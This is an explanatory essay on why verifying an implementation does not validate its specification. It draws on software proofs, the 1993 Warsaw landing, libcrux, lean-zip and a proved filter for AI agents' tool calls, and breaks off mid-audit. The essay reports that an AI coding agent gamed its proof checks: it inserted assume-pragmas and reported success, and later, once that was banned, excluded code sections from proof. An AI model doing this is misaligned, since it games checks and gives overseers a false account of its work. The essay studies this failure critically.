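# Verified Implementations and Wrong Specifications in AI Alignment

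## What it means to verify an implementation and to validate a specification

A specification is an explicit statement of what a system must or must not do. Examples include a logical formula about a computer program, a compliance checklist for a company, a list of weighted criteria for scoring a chatbot's answers (a rubric), and a document of natural-language rules for an AI model (a constitution). The implementation is whatever someone checks against the specification, such as the program, the company's conduct, or the trained model. Verification means checking that the implementation meets the specification, while validation means checking that the specification captures what people want, including the harms they want to avoid.

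A system can do exactly what its specification requires and still hurt someone, because the specification was wrong or left something out. Verifying the implementation therefore doesn't validate the specification. Software engineers have known this for decades. It now matters for AI safety because researchers and companies train and test AI systems against written standards, and in some projects try to prove mathematically that a system meets one.

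The software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation with two questions for the builder. The question for verification is "Am I building the product right?", and the question for validation is "Am I building the right product?" Boehm's formal definitions, from 1984, draw the distinction less clearly. They define validation as evaluating the finished software for compliance with the software requirements, which are a written document that can itself be wrong. Usage still varies. For example, *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) treats formal verification as one kind of validation.

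In ordinary speech, a "correct" program has no bugs, but in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, the word means only that the code conforms to its specification. Hillel Wayne explains this usage in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an essay for the newsletter Computer Things. In his smallest example, the programmer specifies only that a function named "inc" takes an integer and returns an integer, so a version that subtracts one is provably correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports a definition of a specification as the expression that gives a program its correctness conditions, which implies that a program without a specification can be neither correct nor incorrect.

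### Three sets of behaviours

Some notation makes this exact. Call an input, together with what the system does in response, a behaviour. Among all conceivable behaviours, let

- $I$ be the set that people intend or would accept,
- $S$ be the set that the specification accepts,
- $B$ be the set that the system actually produces.

A successful verification establishes $B \subseteq S$, but people care about whether $B \subseteq I$. The proof cannot establish this because it does not involve $I$. The missing premise is $S \subseteq I$, and validation is the process of finding out whether it holds.

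A specification can miss in two directions. It is weak if it accepts something outside $I$, and over-strict if it rejects something inside $I$. Many specifications are both. A weak specification is not yet an accident, since the system may happen never to enter the part of $S$ that lies outside $I$. (Optimising a system against the specification makes that kind of luck less likely.)

Ladkin (2019) points out in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any program meets it. No program can meet a specification that accepts no response to some input. Useful specifications lie between these extremes, and researchers have formal ways of measuring how much a given specification rules out.

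### A sorting program

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers but specifies only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof is valid and trivial, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

The obvious repairs leave gaps of their own. The table takes the input [3, 1, 3], for which the programmer wants [1, 3, 3].

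| Specification of the output | An output it accepts | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending | [ ] | Weak |
| Ascending, as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] | Weak |
| Ascending, as long as the input, with the same distinct values | [1, 1, 3] | Weak |
| Ascending, with every value as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] and nothing else | None, for plain numbers |
| Each number larger than the last, with every value as often as in the input | None | Over-strict |
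| Descending, with every value as often as in the input | [3, 3, 1] | Plainly wrong |

The qualifier "for plain numbers" matters. If the program sorts customer records by surname, two customers named Smith may change places, and the specification doesn't cover whether that is acceptable. It also sets no limit on running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds an ascending one would meet the specification, but it wouldn't finish sorting a shuffled list of thirty items in any useful time.

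The faults also differ in how easy they are to notice. The programmer will notice the over-strict version because they cannot complete a proof for any program. The descending version passes the prover, but anyone who looks at the output will see the mistake. The weak versions are the hardest to notice because a sensible sorting program meets them and produces good output. The proof succeeds, and nobody has a reason to recheck the specification until another program meets it with wrong output.

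The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gives a similar example in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He imagines a program that splits a number $C$ into factors $A$ and $B$, with the specification that $A \times B = C$. Given 14, the verified program returns 1 and 14. The programmer then adds that neither factor may be 1, but the next version could return −1 and −14.

Verification still matters, because a good specification is of little use if nobody checks the program against it. Bernardi and colleagues recount how a team using the proof tool KeY found a bug in the sorting routines that shipped with Python and Java.

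### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a strong tailwind. An A320 relies on wheel brakes, ground spoilers (panels on the wings that rise and destroy lift) and thrust reversers to stop. Fully raising the spoilers or reversing the engines would be dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's logic allowed both only on the ground.

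A computer cannot directly observe that an aircraft is on the ground, so the designers specified a test based on sensor readings. The spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The crew could not override either lock.

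The crew had heard warnings of windshear and came in about 20 knots fast, banking slightly to the right against the crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, so the left shock absorber did not compress, and on the flooded surface the wheels did not spin up. For nine seconds neither condition held. By the time the left gear came down properly, only 1,275 metres of runway remained. The spoilers and reversers then worked as designed, and the wheel brakes, which had their own wheel-speed condition, began working about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One pilot and one passenger died.

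The braking logic had met its specification throughout, but the specification's test for being on the ground was too strict, and one test that is too strict can make a whole rule wrong. With one wheel on the runway and the pilots calling for full reverse thrust, the specification required the system to withhold it, which nobody wanted.

The specification was only part of the problem. The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design of the braking logic as something that affected those decisions. The tailwind was well over the permitted 10 knots, and the crew could still have broken off the landing. Loosening the test would also be risky, because a test that unlocks the spoilers more readily on a wet runway may also unlock them more readily in the air.

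### Proof, model and world

The weak point at Warsaw was the inference from a compressed shock absorber to an aircraft on the ground. Smith argued that every computer system contains an inference of this kind. A program works in terms of a model that keeps some features of the world and drops the rest, and its specification uses the same model. A proof of correctness therefore relates two descriptions that share a model, so Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Smith held that there was no theory of how the model relates to the world.

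Smith's main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because the moon was missing from the model and so would have been missing from any formal specification. The example also shows a limit of the set notation above. The notation assumes that $I$, $S$ and $B$ are all drawn from one list of possible behaviours, but the designers' list at Thule was incomplete.

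Smith conceded that proofs are useful. Writing one forces people to spell out the model and exposes many simple bugs.

The philosopher James Fetzer went much further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that algorithms, as logical structures, are suitable for deductive proof, while programs, as causal models of those structures, are not. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how a program performs was "not even a theoretical possibility". Ladkin replies that Fetzer left specifications out of the argument. He says verification compares a program with a specification, and the one-step proof that a program meets the specification "true" shows that such a comparison is possible. That reply seems right, but it relies on a specification that rules nothing out. For any specification that does rule something out, a conclusion about a physical machine needs a premise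 about the hardware, which a proof about the program text cannot supply.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, accepts this point but denies that it is damaging. Physicists also prove theorems about models and then use them to predict how real planets move. In Paulson's view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. Fetzer's (1990) own summary of the debate reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that the question is how confident people need to be that a system will perform as intended, and that they cannot know whether it will without testing it.

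Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, argues that the danger in practice comes from the specification. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software "stem from unsafe requirements".

### Locating the fault

The lasting point from the dispute is that a proof about a real system shows only that if the assumptions $A$ hold, then $B \subseteq S$. The proof's trusted base is everything it assumes without checking, which typically includes the compiler, the hardware, the runtime and the input data.

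If a verified system does something nobody wanted, and the specification, correctly applied, allows that behaviour, there is a specification gap. More careful checking would not have prevented it. If the specification rules out the behaviour but one of the assumptions failed, the fault is in the trusted base and the proof is still valid. If the specification rules out the behaviour and all the assumptions held, the proof is invalid because of a checking error.

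A gap requires a new specification, a checking error requires a better checker, and a failure in the trusted base requires more verification or testing of the parts that the proof assumed were correct.

Machine-checked proofs rarely contain checking errors. The Computer Things essay describes two possible causes: a bug in the theorem prover, or a leftover instruction to accept a statement without proof. A human auditor, or a language model acting as judge, has no comparable protection against checking errors. Failures in the trusted base are better documented. Paulson mentions that researchers testing C compilers found bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler, but only in its unverified parts. Paulson also asked Gerwin Klein what remains to test in seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. Klein's list includes code that the proof assumes is correct, which belongs to the trusted base. It also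 includes testing whether the kernel's programming interface is what its designers intended, which is validation.

It can be hard to tell a gap from a failed assumption. Programmers once proved binary search correct for integers of unlimited size, but the code failed on real machines, where a large enough sum overflows. The Computer Things essay classifies this as a wrong property but says it could equally be called a broken assumption. The Warsaw case can also be read either way. In such cases, the label matters less than whether anyone wrote down what the proof depended on.

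Many failures fit none of these descriptions because nobody verified the system. In Britain, some older women missed their final invitation to breast-cancer screening. Bernardi and colleagues report the official finding that the national service specifications expressed age in one way and the underlying IT system defined it in another. Verification is meant to catch ordinary mismatches like this between a system and its specification.

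### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018, safety researchers at DeepMind proposed terms for machine learning that cover many of the same ideas. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to put the mug in its new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a misplaced mug. The revealed specification is how the robot actually behaves.

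The ideal, design and revealed specifications correspond to $I$, $S$ and $B$. Only the design specification is stated explicitly; the ideal one is usually in somebody's head, and the revealed one is actual behaviour. Validation compares the ideal specification with the design specification, and verification compares the design specification with the revealed one. Rudner and Toner show that the scheme also works for organisations. Managers who want staff to understand a topic require everyone to attend an annual training session, and the staff comply by sitting through it but mostly ignore it.

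The correspondence is loose for two reasons. A training objective scores behaviour, so it doesn't sharply separate what is accepted from what is rejected. And training a system on an objective does not verify that the system meets it. In one experiment with the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The objective was sound, and the fault lay between the design and revealed specifications. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the opposite fault, specification gaming, as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

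Researchers can separate the two faults in a laboratory by writing $I$ down as a function, which nobody has outside the laboratory. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test environments, each with a reward that the learning agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures the behaviour the researchers wanted. They class an environment as a specification problem if the two functions differ, and as a robustness problem if they agree and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

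Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, told fellow safety engineers that the discrepancy DeepMind described was not unique to machine learning, or even to software. Alexander was replying to a message in which the writer credited Leveson with the rule that engineers should judge safety against what people want, because the specification can always be wrong.

AI systems that take instructions add one difficulty. Srivastava and Fainekos observe in *Safety Beyond Verification* that conventional verification checks properties that designers formulated in advance, but the designers of a general-purpose assistant or robot do not know what its users will ask for. Designers can limit a hospital robot's speed and acceleration and verify that it stays within those limits. But whether it might deliver critical medication to the wrong room depends on tasks and surroundings that nobody had described when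 the designers wrote the specification.

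## Proved software with a wrong or missing specification

AI coding agents have made it far easier to prove things about software, but some of the programs that now pass a prover are still wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a collection of programs that included several such cases. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents write encryption routines, the network protocols that use them, and a chat client in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that suits mathematical proof. The agents ran first on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. A human supervisor set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proof steps.

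SPARK's prover, GNATprove, splits the claims about a program into small logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to automatic solvers. A typical obligation is that an array index stays within its array. GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations in the collection, including 5,039 for a hash map that a person wrote. The total is weak evidence that the software does its job, because the proofs cover different properties in different parts of the software.

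| Part | What the proofs cover | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key agreement | Computes the specified function | Published test answers |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FrodoKEM (post-quantum cryptography) | No run-time errors | Published test answers |
| SSH and IKEv2 protocols | No run-time errors | Connections to OpenSSH and strongSwan |
| TLS 1.3 protocol and chat client | No run-time errors | Published test data, connections to OpenSSL and matrix.org |
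| Certificate authority | Parsers match the data format; otherwise no run-time errors | Unit tests |
| Hash map | Behaves like an abstract map | Unit tests |

"No run-time errors" means the code never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses a variable before setting it. Such a program can still compute the wrong thing every time. To prove more, someone has to write a ghost model, which is a second, mathematical description of the function, used only by the prover. Philipp had ghost models for the parts whose mathematics was simple enough. Where the agent wrote the code, it also wrote the specification, and a human reviewed it.

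Philipp estimates that this way of working cut human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, based on one comparison. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a similar FrodoKEM program and proof, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. Even if the true factor is much smaller, writing and reviewing specifications becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

### Two faults that passed every proof

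SSH is the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. After the two machines have agreed on a shared secret $K$, each of them derives several encryption keys from it. The standard, RFC 4253, prescribes this formula, in which the double bar joins strings end to end:

$$\text{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \text{session id})$$

$H$ is a hash of the handshake and $X$ is a letter that differs from key to key. The agent swapped the two and computed

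$$\text{HASH}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, \text{session id}).$$

GNATprove discharged all 1,190 obligations for the SSH code, but none of them concerned the order of the fields. In the notation of the previous section, the set $S$ included programs that derive keys from these fields in any order, as long as they don't crash. The handshake with OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, appeared to work because that stage depends on $H$ alone, but the first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense. Testing the agent's program against itself would have missed the fault, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys.

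The other fault was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that comes in several sizes. One routine packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's version always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest size, but the larger sizes need more. The code again met every proof obligation. The smallest size also passed the known-answer tests, which compare a program's output byte for byte with published results, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

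Philipp describes the FrodoKEM case as a correct proof of a wrong specification. "Missing" seems more accurate than "wrong", since the proofs covered only run-time errors and there was no complete formal specification of what the encoder should compute. Both cases are specification gaps, since the prover, compiler and hardware all worked correctly.

The checks that worked were much weaker than proof. A known-answer test covers a handful of inputs, and a connection to OpenSSH covers only what happens during that connection. But in both, someone other than the agent supplied the right answer. Philipp warns that when one agent writes both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding can affect both, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong. The same can happen when the agent writes its own specification.

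Some requirements are hard to put into a specification of this kind. An encryption routine can return the right answer and still leak its key if its running time depends on the key, and a proof about inputs and outputs doesn't cover timing. Philipp's team therefore ran two testing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, on some of the routines and rejected the agent's work if either tool found a leak. The test results are useful evidence but not proof, and Philipp lists them in a separate column from the proved properties.

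### Obligations that the agent switched off

Early in the work on ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some obligations. It inserted "pragma Assume", a SPARK instruction that tells the prover to take a statement as given, and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this use of the instruction to the guidance file that the agent loads. The rule stopped this, but the agent then began using a different setting to exclude many sections of code from proof.

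GNATprove made no mistake in either case. Assuming a statement or excluding a section of code moves it from the part that the prover checks into the trusted base. The report of "all obligations discharged" is still true, but it now depends on things that nobody has established. The second evasion is harder to police because programmers have good reasons to exclude some code, such as network code. Philipp therefore rejected an automatic ban and relies on written rules and human review.

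For anyone supervising such a system, this is harder to detect than the SSH fault. A reviewer can list every assumption and exclusion in a program by searching for two keywords, but no keyword search will reveal a property that nobody thought of.

Philipp suggests that standards bodies should publish formal, machine-readable versions of their standards, so that a program with swapped fields would fail its proof. The agent would then not have to transcribe the standard itself. But someone would still have to write the formal version correctly, and specialists have got one wrong.

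### A wrong definition in libcrux

Libcrux is a cryptographic library from Cryspen, a company that specialises in formally verified cryptography. Part of it implements ML-KEM, the US government's standard method for agreeing on a secret key in a way that should resist quantum computers. Cryspen wrote the code in Rust. They also wrote a mathematical definition of ML-KEM to prove the code against, using the proof language F* and following the standard, FIPS 203.

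In February 2026 a competing firm, Symbolic Software, announced that the definition was wrong. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328. To save space, the sender compresses many of them to $d$ bits each, and the recipient expands a compressed value $y$ by multiplying it by $3329/2^d$ and rounding to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor first and then throw away the remainder. Here the divisor is $2^d$, so the correct formula is

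$$\text{Decompress}_d(y) = \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor.$$

Cryspen's definition of decompression added 1664 where the formula has $2^{d-1}$. Half of 3329, rounded down, is 1664. That is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3329 and appears directly above decompression in the same file, so the mistake looks like a copying error.

| $d$ | $y$ | Standard | Cryspen's definition |
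|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The rows for $d = 1$ are the serious ones because ML-KEM uses that setting to encode the individual bits of the secret message. A 0 bit should become 0 and a 1 bit should become 1665, as far from 0 as possible, so that the recipient can tell them apart after the method adds small random errors. Under the wrong definition, a 0 bit becomes 832. Compression turns 832 back into 0 but turns 833 into 1, so an error of one is enough to flip the bit, and a program that followed this definition faithfully would garble messages.

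The definition was wrong, but Cryspen's Rust code used the correct formula, so it should have been impossible to prove that the two matched. Nobody noticed because Cryspen's build settings put the relevant module on a list of modules whose proofs the tool accepts without checking. According to Symbolic Software, the project's status document nevertheless listed the module as fully verified. The wrong constant had been there since the first version of the file, in August 2024.

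If someone had run the proof, it should have failed, and whoever investigated would have found the bad constant. The SPARK cases don't show this benefit of verification. A proof compares two descriptions, and when people write them somewhat independently, a failed proof can expose an error in either one. Programmers can also test a definition directly, with tools such as IronSpec.

Symbolic Software reported two more errors in the same material. The definition of encryption left out a step that converts numbers from one representation to another before adding them. The Rust code included the step, and so did the English comment beside it. The other error was in a proof, where a lemma stated that certain 12-bit values, which run from 0 to 4095, always fit into a single bit. The author had apparently copied the lemma from the 1-bit case without changing the number. The build skipped the proofs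 in that file by default because they were slow, and Symbolic Software found no automated job in the repository that turned them on.

The rounding error can be confirmed with a calculator, although Symbolic Software has an obvious interest in the dispute and its posts are hostile in tone. The same calculation shows that the firm overstated the error when it wrote that the definition disagrees with the standard on every input for all five values of $d$ that it lists. This is true for 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for $d = 11$ the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0 and 1.

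Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, who also wrote the faulty definition, gives Cryspen's side of the argument in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). It responds to an earlier set of bug reports from the same critic and doesn't discuss the rounding constant. Bhargavan says that libcrux is a young library, that Cryspen has not verified all of it, and that the guarantees cover only the verified modules. Two of the recent bugs were in unverified code, and one of them was Bhargavan's own mistake in a fallback routine. Bhargavan wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", and Symbolic Software took this as an invitation to look for some.

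Whether that sentence is still true depends on what counts as code. None of the three errors was in the Rust that users run, and the faulty definition harmed nobody. But Bhargavan also wrote that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen merges any change to the repository. That is hard to reconcile with a build that skipped the proofs in question.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since both report more bugs in unverified code than in specifications. Bhargavan recalls that the developers of HACL*, an older verified library, found bugs in its specifications twice in nine years, and that bugs in the unverified connecting code were more common. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a critical paper by a Symbolic Software researcher, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption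 failures in the messaging app Signal, and four were in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differed greatly in how well they documented what they had proved and whether they routinely ran the proofs.

In April the firm turned to Cryspen's tools with *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026), which criticises Hax, the program that translates Rust into F* for the prover. Hax is part of the trusted base of these proofs, and Bhargavan had already listed it among the components Cryspen needs to review and test.

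### The archive parser and the Lean runtime

The distinction between a missing specification and a failure in the trusted base can seem trivial. In lean-zip, for example, a single malformed file can trigger either kind of fault.

Lean-zip is a program for compressing and unpacking files, and ten AI agents wrote it and proved things about it in Lean, a language for both programming and proof. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte: compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back the original. (Taken alone, this is a weak specification. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it, if the decompressor did the same. Other theorems in the project deal with the compression method itself.)

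*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how a blogger set a Claude agent to attack the program in April 2026. The blogger first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 executions. The agent also wrote 48 files itself, modelled on known attacks against zlib, the standard compression library.

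It found no memory fault in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. Both begin with a number in a ZIP file's header that gives the size of the compressed contents. Lean-zip's archive parser reads this number and requests that much memory without checking it against the actual file size. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes therefore makes the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program handles such a file correctly. Nobody had proved any theorems about the archive parser, so this is a missing specification.

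Now suppose that the header claims the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, $2^{64} - 1$. The request goes to the Lean runtime, a body of C++ code that every Lean program needs in order to run. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping, and the sum wraps around:

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The Lean 4 runtime sets aside about 23 bytes and then lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. This is a buffer overflow, a well-known kind of bug that attackers exploit. Every version of Lean 4 up to that date had it. Every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so no theorem about lean-zip could have removed the bug.

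The parser needs a rule that the stated size must not exceed the file's size, and a proof that the code follows it. The runtime needs a fix in C++, which a Lean developer had already submitted. A parser with that rule would also have rejected the malicious header before it reached the runtime. A fuller specification can therefore sometimes protect a program from a flaw in its trusted base, although other Lean programs would have stayed exposed to the runtime bug.

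The proofs are not the only reason for the verified code's impressive clean result. Lean checks array accesses and manages memory, as many modern languages do, and the agent itself attributed the absence of memory faults to Lean's type system. The fuzzers also found no memory fault in the compiled code of the archive parser, which was unproved. The theorems also prove that data survives the round trip, but an attack that looks for crashes is a poor test of that.

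### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Fuzzing can also supply specifications. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continually fuzzes open-source libraries, using small test programs that each feed arbitrary data to one of a library's functions. A crash indicates a bug, so each test contains the simple specification that the program should not crash on any input.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem restated these tests as theorems and used Claude to prove them. Anthropic announced in October, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the test programs, and the work took a few weeks. Claude proved that each program exits normally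 on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, whereas even 105 million fuzzing runs cover only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

The guarantee has several conditions besides the input size. Each program is a self-contained, single-threaded binary compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory. It runs on a mathematical model of the processor and the relevant behaviour of Linux. Compiling the same library for a laptop produces a different binary, and the proof doesn't automatically carry over. In some cases Claude had to repair the code before it could prove anything, so the theorem holds for the repaired version.

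OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read. The kernel of the proof system Rocq, the component that checks whether a proof is valid, checked them against the stated properties, so people need to examine the properties rather than the proofs. The project had an advantage over the SPARK experiment here, because the AI did not have to decide what counted as correct. The tests already existed, and an automatic conversion turned them into formal statements, though a mistake in the conversion could still produce the wrong theorem. Anthropic published many of the proofs, along with trusted components that it had not released before, and invited others to check them.

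The search for proofs also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some were logic errors rather than memory errors. The search can find logic errors when a test program contains assertions about a library's results, because proving that no assertion fails also checks those results.

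Where a test has no such assertions, the property is so weak that a library could satisfy it while misreading every document, as long as it didn't crash. The SSH program with the swapped fields would also pass, unless the test compared its keys with the correct ones. The proofs also don't cover functions that no test program calls. These gaps don't refute Anthropic's claim, which is limited to the stated properties, but a reader who remembers only that "123 libraries are verified" will overestimate what was proved. The project went further for one program. OpenNET says that Claude proved the Linux kernel's version of zlib correct against RFC 1950, the published description of the format.

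Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and name the properties instead. When proofs took years, Keles argues, readers could assume that a researcher with a reputation at stake had not spent those years on something trivial. Proofs that can be produced quickly remove that assurance. Keles approves of proving things about compiled binaries, since this takes the compiler out of the trusted base (Philipp's proofs depend on an unverified compiler). But the trusted base still includes the models of the processor and of Linux, which need separate validation.

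A no-crash property is easy to understand, but stronger guarantees require people to approve much longer specifications. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google used AI agents to prove that the machine code of Signal's protocol library has properties such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. These properties concern the logic of the protocol, a level at which the SPARK collection had no proofs. Lean's kernel checked about 6.5 million lines of proof against specifications that an agent had written under human guidance. The specifications and the model of the processor total about 26,000 lines, and the kernel cannot check whether those lines describe what Signal's users need.

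## A proved filter for the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as functions that look up an order, issue a refund or change a booking. Nobody can yet prove much about which action the model will choose. But developers can put a small program between the model and its tools, and prove that it lets through only the actions allowed by a set of agent rules, which serve as the specification.

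Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built such a filter in Lean 4, the language of the lean-zip proofs. The filter did what they proved it would do, but in their tests its rules failed to cover some harm and blocked a great deal of legitimate work.

### From a proposed call to a decision

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent proposes to exchange an item in a customer's order. The agent makes an ordinary tool call, with the order number and the new item as arguments. LEANGUARD intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's systems and treats it as untrusted data. A component called the adapter reads the shop's database and collects the facts needed to apply the rules, such as who owns the order and whether it has arrived. The filter also keeps a log of earlier events.

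The filter doesn't count anything the model writes, or any text in a tool's output, as evidence, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed. The customer has to confirm on a separate, trusted screen, and that confirmation works only once, for that exact exchange.

The filter then evaluates three kinds of rule. A permit puts an action in a class that the agent may perform, and the filter refuses any action without one. A requirement adds a condition, for example that the customer owns the order. A prohibition blocks an action outright. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to have read the order's status before changing it.

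Let $c$ stand for the proposed call together with the collected facts and the log, and let $\mathcal{P}$, $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ be the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to it. The decision is

$$D(c) = \text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \neg f(c) \;\wedge\; \text{ErrorFree}(c).$$

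In words, at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no rule ran into an error. Without the last condition, a rule such as "the order is not cancelled" could evaluate to true merely because the database had no entry for the order's status.

Sankar and colleagues also defined the meaning of their rule language separately, in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. They proved that the program's decision always agrees with that definition. The program therefore returns "allow" only if the call satisfies the formula above, and the runtime passes a call to a tool only after the program returns "allow".

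The theorem holds for every set of rules, even one with a single permit that is always true. The guarantee also assumes that the adapter reports the database accurately, that every call that matters passes through the filter, and that an unverified step correctly turns the customer's words into a record of consent.

### Forbidden calls and the cost of stopping them

The main test used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company under written instructions. A language model drafted Lean rules from those instructions, and people reviewed and corrected them. The final 45 rules take up 583 lines and cover the 43 tools that the agents could use. They include only the instructions that a check on tool calls can enforce.

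Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without the filter, with a filter that gave no reason for a refusal, and with a filter that named the violated rule and added a hint.

| | No filter | Filter | Filter with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes in which a judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
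| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The 33 calls are more informative than the zeros, which follow from the design. They occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes, or 2%. This is an undercount, because the researchers found them by replaying recorded episodes and could not tell from a replay whether a customer had agreed to a change. In the filtered runs, 338 of the 1,702 stopped calls were changes that the customer had not confirmed. The paper also tests two other filters and finds forbidden calls in 1.6% of ToolSafe's episodes and 2.6% of Progent's. That comparison favors LEANGUARD because it scores all three filters by LEANGUARD's own rules.

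Overall, task success fell by 3.8 percentage points when refusals came without an explanation. With feedback, it fell by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. On the shop's tasks, however, it fell by 7.9 points even with feedback. One of the shop's rules lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's instructions. This rule blocked 158 calls, which may explain part of the drop on the shop's tasks.

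### The 88 flagged episodes

The figures of 9.7%, 5.6% and 6.5% come from a language-model judge that read each conversation and decided whether an executed call had broken the benchmark's written instructions. The judge could therefore catch violations of instructions that nobody had translated into Lean. It was the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which also simulated the customers and was one of the agents under test.

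With feedback on, the judge flagged 97 calls in 88 episodes. The filter had allowed all 97, so none broke the Lean rules as the filter evaluated them. Sankar and colleagues audited the episodes and sorted the calls by why the judge had flagged them.

| Reason for the flag | Calls |
|---|---|
| Consent, where the filter had a confirmation on record | 38 |
| A fact in the database that the judge could not see | 22 |
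| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 14 |
| A transfer to a human agent | 11 |
| Consent, for an action that needs no confirmation under the Lean rules | 7 |
| A call that only read data | 3 |
| Other | 2 |

At least 36 of these look like errors by the judge. In 22 cases, it lacked a fact it needed to decide correctly. For example, it objected when agents activated roaming for customers whose phones were abroad, because only the filter had access to their location. In another 14, it objected to the order in which the agent handled requests, which the benchmark's instructions don't regulate.

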